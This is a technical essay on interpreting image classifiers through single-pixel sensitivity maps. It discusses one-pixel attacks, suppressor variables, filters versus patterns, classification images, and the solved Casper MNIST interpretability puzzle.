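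In a successful attack, the effect of the changed pixel starts as a small spot and spreads through the layers. In one example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. This makes sense because each filter combines neighbouring positions, so a single pixel's reach grows with every layer.

A propagation map shows where a change spreads, but not how much it affects the classifier's answer. Vargas and Su show two failed attacks in which the difference spread strongly. The probability of the correct class fell from 99% to 52% in one, but only from 100% to 99% in the other. Across 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the average size of the internal differences did not distinguish the two groups.

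They also tested whether the exact position matters. For each successful attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they applied the same colour change to a random pixel elsewhere in the image, and to one of the eight pixels touching the original.

| | LeNet | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

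LeNet is a small, early convolutional network. The first row is a share of all the images, and the other two are shares of the successful attacks. When a change to one pixel fooled the classifier, the same change to a neighbouring pixel also fooled it about a third of the time, roughly seven to ten times as often as the same change to a random pixel.

Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the areas of the image from which units take their input, rather than in individual pixels. This is reasonable because neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, and the similar figures for two quite different networks support it. But the attack failed on two thirds of the neighbouring pixels, and a filter can give very different weights to adjacent pixels. They also did not test a network without filters. If the neighbours of vulnerable pixels were just as vulnerable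 in a fully connected network, like the one Jalili Torkamani and colleagues used, receptive fields could not be the whole explanation.

*AESOP* found similar clustering on MNIST. Checking every second pixel in each direction, which covers a quarter of all positions, would still have found 94.53% of the attacks.

### Is a bright spot "the" important pixel?

The brightest pixel in a map is usually not uniquely important. It may be only slightly brighter than its neighbours, and a different replacement value could make one of them the brightest. It is safer to treat the brightest pixel as marking an area, and to check how far that area extends by looking at the surrounding values or covering a small patch.

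An image may also have several such areas. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports that the vulnerable points in an image are "diverse and not unique". With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, one-pixel attacks succeeded on 43.4% of images when they could change any pixel, 41.6% when limited to the object, and 18.2% when limited to the background. Most of the vulnerable images had a weak point on the object, but many also had one in the background.

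A bright spot might also mark a place with no information about the class. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, using images of a single straight line on an empty background. The class depended only on the line's angle, with 0 to 40 degrees in one class and all other angles in the other. They trained 75 small convolutional networks on every possible image of this kind, and all of the networks reached 100% accuracy. Then they flipped each pixel of each image in turn.

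Every network misclassified some images when a single pixel was flipped. All of these images showed lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the class changes. Kügler and colleagues' heat maps were often brightest some distance from the line, where a flipped pixel leaves the line intact and a person could still easily read the angle. They had expected the damaging pixels to lie along the line's edges, since a flip there makes the angle harder to read. The networks classified every valid image correctly, but none of those images contained a stray dot, so the networks had not learned to ignore one.

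### Habits learned from the data set

Sometimes a classifier is oddly sensitive to one pixel because of its training data. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) demonstrates this by deliberately altering one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image so that it indicates the class. Networks trained on these images quickly reached very high training accuracy but classified only about 15% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Vision transformers also learned the shortcut. Sensitivity maps of the training images might well show the altered pixel as an isolated bright spot, with the object nearly blank.

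MNIST may contain a subtler cue of this kind, because its makers centred each digit by its centre of mass. An upright 1 spans the height of its 20 by 20 box with its ink spread evenly, so about four of the image's 28 rows stay blank above it and four below. A 7 has a heavy bar at the top, which raises its centre of mass. If that centre is two rows above the middle of the box, centring moves the digit down two rows and leaves only two blank rows below it. A 7 can then have ink in the third or fourth row from the bottom, where an upright 1 has none.

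In an online discussion of a small, sparse MNIST network (one with few connections), a commenter suggested that the network exploits this. Two of its units seemed to act as "not a 1" detectors, and both responded strongly to the foot of a 7. The same explanation applies to 2 and 3. A 3 has most of its ink on the right, so centring shifts it to the left, and the tail of a 2 can reach places on the right that a 3 never does. If so, the network recognises digits largely by ruling out the others based on how far the ink extends from the centre, and makes little use of curves or how strokes connect.

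The commenter based this interpretation on pictures of the network's weights and did not test it. If it is right, a sweep should show that erasing the foot of a 7 raises the logit for "1", and that adding ink near the bottom edge of a 1 lowers it. A sweep that only erases ink would miss the second effect. Either effect may be too small to change the answer. In *AESOP*, the outermost ring of pixels makes up about 14% of the image but accounted for only 1.77% of successful one-pixel changes.

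Strange values at the edges can also come from the network's random starting weights. In a fully connected network, each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it is attached to. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the data never change its weights, so they keep their starting values unless some other part of the training shrinks them. Lighting that pixel then shows the effect of what remains of those values, not a learned response. Retraining from a different random start would distinguish the two, because only a learned response should reappear.

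A sweep of a few MNIST digits takes seconds and can reveal that ink in an unexpected place counts for or against a class. Finding out why requires an experiment on the suspected cause. For the 7 and the 1, one could move some 7s up by two rows and see whether the logit for "1" rises. A stronger test is to centre every digit by its box instead of its centre of mass and retrain the network. If the commenter is right, ink near the bottom edge should then count much less against a 1.

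## Should a sensitivity map look like the average image of a class?

The commenter's idea about 7s and 1s depends on where the two digits usually have ink, which the class averages show without a classifier. A sensitivity map for "7" that looks like a blurred 7 doesn't prove that the classifier learned the right thing, because a useless classifier can have a map that matches a class average perfectly. A scatter of speckles doesn't prove that something went wrong either, since a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors can have a map unlike any average.

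### How to compare a map with an average

The simplest way to compare a sensitivity map with a class's average image is to view them side by side. A correlation coefficient, computed from the two images' values at each pixel, is less subjective. It is 1 if one image is a positive multiple of the other, with or without an added constant, and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The result of either comparison depends on which map and which average are used.

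Erasing maps are a bad choice for this comparison. If a classifier's score is the total amount of ink, every pixel has a weight of 1, and the erasing map of any image is a copy of that image. The average of the maps for all the 7s is then the average 7, with a correlation of 1, yet this classifier can't tell a 7 from a 2 with the same amount of ink. For any weighted sum, the average erasing map over a class is the class average multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the weights, so some resemblance is likely whatever the classifier has learned.

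Changing every pixel by the same amount avoids this problem. For a weighted sum, the map is then proportional to the weights, as a gradient map is. The comparisons below use maps of this kind.

A single class average can also mislead when the score compares two classes, such as the logit for 7 minus the logit for 1. Both digits often have ink in the middle of the frame, so ink there does little to separate them, but the average 7 is still bright there. Subtracting the average 1 from the average 7 removes the shared ink, leaving positive values where 7s have more ink and negative values where 1s do. These are the signs one would expect in a map of the two-class score. For a probability from a ten-class network, the closest equivalent is the class's own average minus a mean of the other classes' averages, weighted by their probabilities.

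### The best weights for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the relation between the map and the averages can be worked out exactly. Suppose the two classes have average images m_1 and m_0, and that the images in each class scatter around their average in the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) way. A covariance matrix C describes the scatter. Its diagonal holds each pixel's variance, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Up to a constant, the log of the probability density of an image x in a class with average m is:

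−½ (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of class 1 are this expression for m_1 minus the same expression for m_0. The term xᵀ C⁻¹ x appears in both and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are:

w = C⁻¹ (m_1 − m_0)

No classifier makes fewer errors on such data than this one. Its map is the difference between the averages, multiplied by C⁻¹. If the pixels are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, C⁻¹ divides every value by that variance, so the map has the same shape as the difference. Otherwise, the map and the difference almost always have different shapes.

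Unequal variances alone can make the weights look very different from the difference between the class averages. If the pixels are uncorrelated, each weight is the difference between the averages at that pixel divided by the pixel's variance within the classes. Suppose 1% of 7s and no 1s have ink at a pixel near the bottom edge, so ink there is rare but strong evidence for a 7. At a pixel further up, 60% of 7s and 20% of 1s have ink. With full ink as 1, the averages differ by 0.01 at the first pixel and by 0.4 at the second. The variances, averaged over the two classes, are about 0.005 and 0.2. Both pixels therefore get a weight of about 2, although the second is 40 times as bright in the difference image.

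MNIST meets neither condition. Pixels in the corners hardly vary, and neighbouring pixels vary together because a pen stroke is usually more than one pixel wide. The classes aren't Gaussian either. A class made of two opposite kinds of image can have an average that resembles neither.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem with classifiers that use electrode recordings or brain scans to predict what a person is doing. Many read a large weight on an electrode as a sign that the brain activity of interest was present there. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that this reading can be badly wrong. They distinguish a *filter*, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel (for images,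 each pixel).

A filter has two jobs, to amplify the signal and to cancel noise, and a single weight doesn't reveal which job it is doing. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) goes further and argues that the noise largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. But if S is the classifier's score, a simple formula converts the filter w into the pattern a:

a = C_x w / Var(S), or for one pixel, a_i = Cov(x_i, S) / Var(S)

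Here C_x is the covariance matrix of the images from both classes pooled. A pixel gets a large pattern value if it tends to be bright when the score is high, whether or not the classifier uses that pixel.

### A pixel of pure noise and a pair of copies

Suppose pixel 1 contains the class signal, which is +1 or −1, plus random noise, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so they can be negative. If the noise is 0.7, an image of the positive class has pixel values of 1.7 and 0.7. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1, the signal. This works for any amount of noise, so the weights (1, −1) classify every image correctly.

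If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses only pixel 1 is right about 84% of the time, and one that uses only pixel 2 does no better than guessing. A classifier that uses both can be right 100% of the time. Pixel 2 is a suppressor pixel, one that carries no class information alone but helps the classifier cancel noise in other pixels. Its average is zero in both classes, yet its sensitivity is as large as that of pixel 1. Similarly, in photographs taken under varying light, a patch of bare wall carries no information about the object in front of it, but a classifier could use the wall's brightness to correct the object's pixels for the lighting.

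A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative channel. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The second channel has no class information, but its best weight is twice that of the first.

The opposite mismatch occurs when two pixels are exact copies of each other. The class averages differ equally at both, but a classifier needs only one of them. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and even (3, −2) all give the same score for every real image. The covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula for the best weights doesn't single out any of these, and the result depends on the training procedure. Training updates both weights identically at every step, so the difference between their random starting values can survive, much as the starting values of always-blank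 pixels do. Adjacent MNIST pixels are often nearly copies, which is one reason a map can be speckled even when the classifier works well.

The table compares the two cases. The copies carry the class signal, +1 or −1, without noise, and the classifier happens to use only the first copy.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal plus noise, and noise alone** | | |
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Difference of class averages | 2 | 0 |
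| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| **Two copies** | | |
| Weight | 1 | 0 |
| Difference of class averages | 2 | 2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the pattern agrees with the class averages and the weights do not. In the first case, this helps someone who wants to know where the signal is. In the second, the pattern shows a pixel at full strength even though the classifier does not use it.

Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid, in effect a tiny image. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression and at most 0.76 when a penalty kept the weights small or few. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper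 right corner, where there was no class signal. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

The covariance of each channel with the class label did equally well and requires no classifier. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is always proportional to this covariance, which for two classes is proportional to the difference between the class averages. This holds even if the classifier makes many errors, so a pattern that resembles the class averages is weak evidence that the classifier classifies well.

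### Is a map wrong to highlight a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how a range of explanation methods treat a suppressor. In their data, one feature contains signal and noise, and the other, the suppressor, contains only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. The best weight for the suppressor is −c s_1 / s_2 times the weight for the signal feature, so it is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

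They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the class, which rules out the suppressor. Most of the methods fail that standard because they give the suppressor a non-zero value. These include gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), SHAP (a common way of estimating Shapley values) and pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures how much the classifier's error grows. In one of their settings, with a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the formulas give weights of almost equal size and opposite sign. Removing the signal feature then raises the mean squared error by about 1.02, and removing the suppressor raises it by about 0.25. The pattern and a few other methods that account for correlations in the data give the suppressor exactly zero.

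The suppressor does affect the classifier. In the two-pixel example, changing pixel 2 changes the score as much as changing pixel 1 does, so a map that showed zero for pixel 2 would be false. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that such weights are not a sign of a badly fitted model, since the model needs them to remove noise. A sensitivity map that highlights a suppressor describes the model correctly and misleads only readers who take it as a map of where the class information lies.

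Wilming and colleagues answer that people do read maps this way. They describe a pathologist who recognises some familiar structures in a highlighted tissue image, ignores the unfamiliar ones, and so comes away with stronger false beliefs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world can't change the thing being predicted, just as repainting the wall won't turn a cat into a dog. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between applications.

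The reply is convincing for a sweep, which measures only the model's response. Showing suppressors on the map is also useful in practice. Suppose a new camera makes the noise in pixel 2 independent of the noise in pixel 1. The classifier with weights (1, −1) now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls from 100% to about 76%, below the 84% that pixel 1 would have achieved alone. A reader could anticipate this risk from a map that shows the dependence on pixel 2, but not from the class averages, which are the same for both cameras.

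Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance can also fail on non-linear problems. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. One feature contains the first signal plus noise, another contains the second signal minus the same noise, and a third contains only the noise. Neither of the first two features is associated with the class on its own, so under the definition they would count as unimportant, like the third, although no classifier can succeed without them.

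Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal for such cases. It fits a linear approximation to the model around one image, then converts the weights into a pattern using training images that resemble it. In the three-feature example, this gives zero to the noise feature and keeps the other two. The conversion uses the approximate model's output instead of the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task rather than the model. PatternLocal did better than competing methods on artificial images with known answers. However, it needs enough training images close to the image being explained, and it would still assign importance to a copy of a feature even if the model didn't use that copy.

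### Classification images

Another way to see which patterns a classifier responds to is to show it random noise. Human vision researchers have used this technique, called classification images, since the 1990s. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied it to MNIST. They fed a convolutional network a million 28 by 28 noise images, sorted them by the digit the network assigned to each, and averaged each group. Noise images that happen to be slightly bright where ink counts toward a digit end up in that digit's group, and averaging cancels the rest of the noise.

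The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network classified most of the noise images as 8. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back to it, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled a 2. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, gave averages that did not look like digits.

Borji and Lin then used each set of ten images as a simple classifier. They multiplied a test digit by each of the ten images, pixel by pixel, added up the products for each image, and chose the digit whose image gave the largest total.

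| Ten images used to classify MNIST digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Class averages of real digits | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression weights | 83.8% |

The images that looked like digits did worst, although they came from the better classifier. The convolutional network classifies 99.2% of test digits correctly, against 92.46% for logistic regression. These images probably did worst because no single image can capture how the network combines pixels, while a linear classifier consists entirely of such images. Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features much as human vision does. A more modest explanation is that convolution and pooling tie neighbouring pixels together, which makes a speckled map less likely.

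The mathematics of filters and patterns explains why the logistic regression images don't look like digits. Pixels in white noise are uncorrelated and equally variable, so converting a filter to a pattern changes only the scale. For a linear two-class score and Gaussian noise, the average of the noise images labelled 1 minus the average of those labelled 0 is proportional to the weights. A classification image is therefore closer to a sensitivity map than to a class average, and it shows suppressors too. The method resembles a sweep of a blank canvas, except that all the pixels change at once, and it has the same drawback that the inputs are unlike the training images.

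Classification images can reveal features that a network uses but that the average image of a class lacks. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabelled those images as 1s. The resulting network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every 0 with a cross as a 1. Its classification images showed a strong response at the position of the cross, although the average of ordinary 1s contains no cross.

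Results on photographs were weaker. The classification images for CIFAR-10 did not resemble the classes, perhaps because the objects are not aligned as digits are. They classified 23.71% of test images correctly, compared with 28.69% for the class averages. On ImageNet, the classification images from the best of seven networks had an accuracy of 0.18%, where chance is 0.1%, and that network assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. These results may be partly due to the size of the noise images, which were 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the photographs the networks were trained on.

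### Averaging real images by the model's response

The same averaging works with real images. One multiplies each image by the classifier's score, or by the activation of a single unit inside the network, and averages the results. Subtracting the mean image first gives Cov(x_i, S), the pattern of Haufe and colleagues without its scaling. The table shows the result of each kind of average for a linear score.

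| What is averaged | Result | Shows suppressors? |
|---|---|---|
| White noise, weighted by the score | the weights, w | yes |
| Real images, weighted by the score | the pattern, C_x w | no, if the score tracks the class well |
| The same, then multiplied by C_x⁻¹ | the weights, w | yes |
| Real images, grouped by true class | the class averages | no |

The third row corrects for the correlations between real pixels, and Borji and Lin note that it is an ordinary linear regression of the response on the pixels. It fails if some pixels are exact copies of others or never vary, because C_x then has no inverse.

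An activation-weighted average of real digits tends to look like a digit because it is a blend of digits. Even a unit with random weights would usually give smooth, stroke-like shapes, since multiplying by C_x emphasises the ways in which digits vary most. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of what the unit has learned. The same caution applies to Borji and Lin's results with random textures built from the main ways in which the training images vary. Replacing white noise with these textures made the classification images look more like digits and raised their accuracy on MNIST from 25.8% to 35.5%. But the textures have correlations like those of real digits, so the result is closer to the pattern, and further from the weights, than with white noise.

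### Class averages come first in training

A trained classifier's sensitivity map need not match the class averages, but there is good evidence that maps are close to them early in training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks begin by learning an essentially linear classifier. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) worked out the stages of learning for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes.

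If all the weights start at zero, the neuron at first gives the same output for every image. Each image of class 1 then pushes every weight up in proportion to the pixel's value, and each image of class 0 pushes it down in the same way. With equally many images in each class, the net push is proportional to the difference between the class averages. As training continues, the weights turn towards C⁻¹ (m_1 − m_0), the best linear solution for Gaussian data. After that, they respond to finer statistics that averages and covariances don't capture. The neuron's map therefore resembles the difference of averages at first and moves away from it as the neuron improves, so a close match could mean that training stopped too early.

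Deeper networks can't be solved in this way, so Refinetti and colleagues tested them by replacing the CIFAR-10 training photographs with random images that kept only each class's average and covariances. For about the first 50 training steps, a residual network trained on these images did as well on real test photographs as one trained on real photographs. With more realistic synthetic images, the match lasted for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on the images' quality. A vision transformer and a residual network pretrained on ImageNet learned in the same order.

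Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed images of one class as little as possible to make their pixel statistics match those of another class. A Pekinese dog given the pixel statistics of goldfish is still obviously a dog, but with slightly reddish fur. Early in training, networks often assigned the altered images to the class whose statistics they matched. When CIFAR-10 images were altered to match another class's averages and covariances, one convolutional network made this error more than 40% of the time after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, after 65,536 steps, the figure had often fallen below 10%.

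MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed very little of this decline. Belrose and colleagues think this is because averages and covariances are enough to produce realistic digits and clothes, as their synthetic digits showed. If so, maps for MNIST should stay closer to these simple statistics than maps for photographs do. They still needn't look like the averages, since the covariances also shape the weights. None of these experiments measured single-pixel sensitivities, but measuring them in copies of a network saved during training could show how quickly the resemblance fades.

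The same order appears in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real photographs and from random images with the same average and covariances. After that, it did better on the real photographs. In a simplified model, they prove that the number of examples needed to learn correlations between pairs of pixels grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the number needed to learn a certain kind of finer structure grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of pixels. This gap can disappear if the finer structure is related to the pairwise correlations.

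The cause of this order in real networks is less certain. *Position* (2026) points out that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple statistics happen to describe these patterns in natural data, or in the data people choose to collect. Deliberately changing the training data would help separate the two explanations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom do this at realistic scales because of the cost.

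## What would a sweep show on a network whose rule is known?

Nobody can write down the rule that most image classifiers have learned, so we usually have no correct map to check a sensitivity map against. One exception is a small MNIST network that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released as a puzzle in February 2023. Casper invented a rule that divides the digits into two classes, trained the network on the resulting labels and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The rule is now public, so we can work out what a single-pixel sweep of this network should show.

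### The puzzle and its answer

Casper's rule gives label 1 to about half of the MNIST images and label 0 to the rest. Casper disclosed that the network got 95.58% of the test images right, said the rule could be described in one sentence, and supplied one hint image, a handwritten 1. Entrants could use any tool, including saliency maps, but to win they also had to explain how the network worked internally.

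Casper later described the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The rule uses the L1 distance between two images, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance from the hint image get label 1, and those in between get label 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle, and Heimersheim described the solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023). The network has two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 200 neurons and two output logits. Its answer depends only on the logit difference, the logit for label 1 minus the logit for label 0.

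Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recorded how strongly the 200 neurons responded to the MNIST images and plotted the responses along the two directions in which they varied most, which captured roughly 90% of the variation. The images lay on two straight arms that met in a V, with label 0 at the corner and label 1 further out on both arms.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also generated pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. The pictures for the logit difference and other combinations of neurons were unclear at first, but those for single neurons were easier to read. Some showed a 1 with stripes across it, and others showed the negative of a 1. The hint image was the most extreme image on one arm. The most extreme image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't seem to help, but the negative of the hint image matched that arm's direction perfectly. They concluded that 48 neurons detect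 the "1", 31 detect its negative (the "anti-1") and 121 do nothing useful.

Trial and error then gave them a formula for the labels. For an image x with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a hint image c with values from 0 to 1, it uses the number

T(x) = the sum over all pixels of x_i (c_i − ½)

| T(x) | Number of MNIST images | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Above −7,762 | about 17,000 | 1 |
| Between −17,305 and −7,762 | about 29,000 | 0 |
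| Below −17,305 | about 14,000 | 1 |

(The opening summary of their post misprints one of the labels, but the rest of the post matches this table.) The formula gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. A closer match would be surprising, because the network mislabels more than 4% of its test images.

### Setting neurons to zero gave the wrong answer

A formula that predicts the labels could still be wrong about how the network produces them, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn switched off the detectors to see what would change. Their first attempt, setting the neurons to zero, failed because the anti-1 detectors rest below zero when they have nothing to detect, not at zero as the researchers had assumed. Setting them to zero raised their activations, and the network gave almost every image the label 1.

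Replacing each neuron's value with the lowest value it took on any image in the data set worked much better. For images on the anti-1 side, switching off the anti-1 detectors this way reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the "1" detectors hardly affected it. The reverse was true for images on the "1" side.

They then applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. The method replaces values inside a network with values from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the network should behave as before. Redwood Research prefers swapping to zeroing because the network really produces the swapped values, whereas it may never produce a zero.

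In this network, the explanation allowed three kinds of swap:

- An unused neuron could take its value from any image.
- A detector that should be inactive could take its value from any other image on which it should be inactive.
- A detector that should be active could take its value from an image with a similar T.

93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same when all the swaps were made at once, provided that the images in the last group differed in T by no more than about 1%. This strongly supports the explanation, though Redwood Research cautions that the method can't rule out every incorrect one. The labels that changed depend on something the explanation leaves out.

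### Why the two rules agree

Casper's rule uses a distance and the solvers' rule uses a weighted sum, yet they are nearly the same rule. To see why, put both images on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that every pixel of the hint image is either 0 or 1. Where the hint is blank, the difference |x_i − c_i| is x_i. Where the hint has ink, it is 1 − x_i. One expression covers both cases:

|x_i − c_i| = c_i + x_i (1 − 2c_i) = c_i − 2 x_i (c_i − ½)

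Adding up all the pixels gives

L1 distance = sum(c) − 2 × the sum of x_i (c_i − ½)

The first term is the amount of ink in the hint image, which never changes. The second is −2T, with T on the 0 to 1 scale. The distance therefore falls as T rises, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of T.

The real hint image has some grey pixels, mostly at the edges of the stroke. For a grey pixel, the right-hand side of the formula is too large by 2 × (the smaller of x_i and c_i) × (1 − the larger of the two). This error peaks at ½ when both pixels are mid-grey, and it is zero if either pixel is fully black or white. MNIST images are mostly blank background and solid ink, so the total error should be small.

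The formula also explains the anti-1. For a black-and-white hint, T is half the ink on the hint's stroke minus half the ink elsewhere. An image with no ink on the stroke gets label 1 if it has less ink than about 61 full pixels, label 0 from there up to about 136, and label 1 again beyond that. The anti-1 images are therefore heavily inked digits that mostly avoid the stroke. A bold 0 with an empty middle fits, which is probably why a 0 was the most extreme image on that arm.

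### The map of a single image

Nobody appears to have published a single-pixel sweep of this network. The maps described below are derived from the rule and the detectors, not measured.

A miniature version with 3 by 3 pixels makes the pattern easy to check. Let the hint image be a vertical bar that fills the middle column, and let D be the L1 distance from it. The score for label 1 is

score = max(0, 2 − D) + max(0, D − 5)

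The first term acts as a "1" detector and the second as an anti-1 detector. The network labels an image 1 if its score is above zero. We sweep three base images, blanking the pixels that have ink and filling in those that don't. We divide each difference in score by the change in the pixel, x_i − v, so a positive value always means that ink at that position raises the score.

| Base image | D | Score | Effect of ink in the middle column | Effect of ink elsewhere |
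|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Top row only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring (all but the centre) | 7 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The bar's map reproduces the hint image. The ring has the same label and score, but its map is the negative of the hint image. The image in between has an empty map, because neither detector is active and changing one pixel isn't enough to activate either.

The full network should behave the same way. The map of the logit difference should show a positive 1 on a negative background for an image close to the hint, and the signs should be reversed for a distant image. The map should be faint for images well inside the band. Real maps would be rougher, probably with stripes like those in the solvers' pictures of single neurons.

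Whether the map shows the 1 depends on the colour scale and the kind of sweep. The weight c_i − ½ is +½ on the stroke and −½ off it, so an absolute scale, which drops the sign, would give every pixel the same shade. The 1 would disappear, except perhaps for a thin outline where the hint image is grey. On a bold 0, an erasing sweep without the division would trace the 0 and show little of the 1 that the rule depends on.

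A blank canvas counts as a near image because its T is 0, well above −7,762. Lighting one pixel at a time should therefore produce the positive 1. A single set of blank-canvas maps would not show that the effect reverses for 14,000 of the real images.

### Why the sweep has to read logits

Changing a pixel from blank to full ink moves T by at most 255 × ½, or about 128. The band is 9,543 wide, so crossing it takes at least 75 such changes. A sweep that recorded only the label would therefore show no sensitive pixels for nearly every image.

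By a rough estimate, 2.6% of the images are exceptions. The band holds about 29,000 images, or three for each unit of T. If images are equally dense around its two edges, about 1,550 of the 60,000 lie within 128 of an edge, and only these could change label under the rule when one pixel changes. The network may be more fragile than the rule, as Kügler and colleagues' line classifiers were when a stray dot appeared.

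The logit difference has no such threshold. For example, if it rose by 10 as T moved 10,000 beyond the edge of the band, a full change to one pixel would shift it by about 0.13. That shift is small but easy to measure, and the pattern of signs across hundreds of pixels would be clear.

### A model that shows the template in its weights

There is some independent evidence for the reversal of signs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained a new model on the same task. Their model multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the input instead of passing each sum through a ReLU. Its logit difference can be rewritten exactly as a sum of squares:

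logit difference = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

Each v is an image-shaped set of weights, v · x is the weighted sum of the pixels, and λ gives the strength and sign of that term. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive λ, with the others at or close to zero. Its v showed the 1 in one colour and the surroundings in the other, and that term alone was enough to do the task. One of the two smaller terms seemed to penalise diagonal strokes, which they attributed to slight overfitting.

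A square is large when the sum inside it is strongly positive or strongly negative, so one term can detect both the 1 and the anti-1. Biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums, also helped the model greatly, probably because the middle of the rule's band is at T = −12,533 rather than zero. With a suitable constant, the main term becomes a multiple of (T + 12,533)², which is large on both sides of the band and small inside it.

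We can work out the sweep of such a term exactly. If changing a pixel lowers T by d, the term falls by a multiple of

2 (T + 12,533) d − d²

The first part contains the template, and its sign depends on which side of the band's centre the image is on. The second part is a small correction, at most about 1.3% of the first at the edge of the band, so a gradient map and a sweep should look almost the same for images with label 1. Unlike the miniature example, this model has no flat region at the centre, and its maps should grow stronger the further an image is from there.

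However, this evidence is about a different model. Pearce and colleagues state that their method does not work on Casper's original architecture. They also describe the rule in terms of cosine similarity, which ignores how dark an image is overall. Casper describes an L1 distance, which depends heavily on the amount of ink.

### Averages hide the rule

Averaging the maps of many images largely cancels the opposite signs. Suppose a pixel's effect per unit of ink is equally strong on both sides of the band and zero inside it. Of the roughly 31,000 images with label 1, about 17,000 have maps that show the positive 1 and 14,000 have maps that show the negative, so all but 3,000 cancel. The average map shows a 1 at about a tenth of its strength in a single map, or a twentieth when all 60,000 images are included.

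Even the sign of this remainder is weak evidence about the rule. If the effect were 1.2 times as strong for distant images as for near ones, the average would be almost exactly zero, and if it were twice as strong, the average would show the 1 in negative. Plotting software that stretches the colour range could then make the remainder look strong, and a reader might conclude that the network detects anything except a 1.

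Averaging erasing maps can be worse, because the result may look meaningful. In the miniature example, erasing the bar's three pixels gives +1 at each. Erasing the ring's pixels gives −1 at the two in the middle column and +1 at the other six. The average of the two maps is +½ at the centre and at the six pixels outside the middle column, and 0 at the top and bottom of the middle column. It has no negative values, although ink at each of the nine positions lowers the score for one of the two images.

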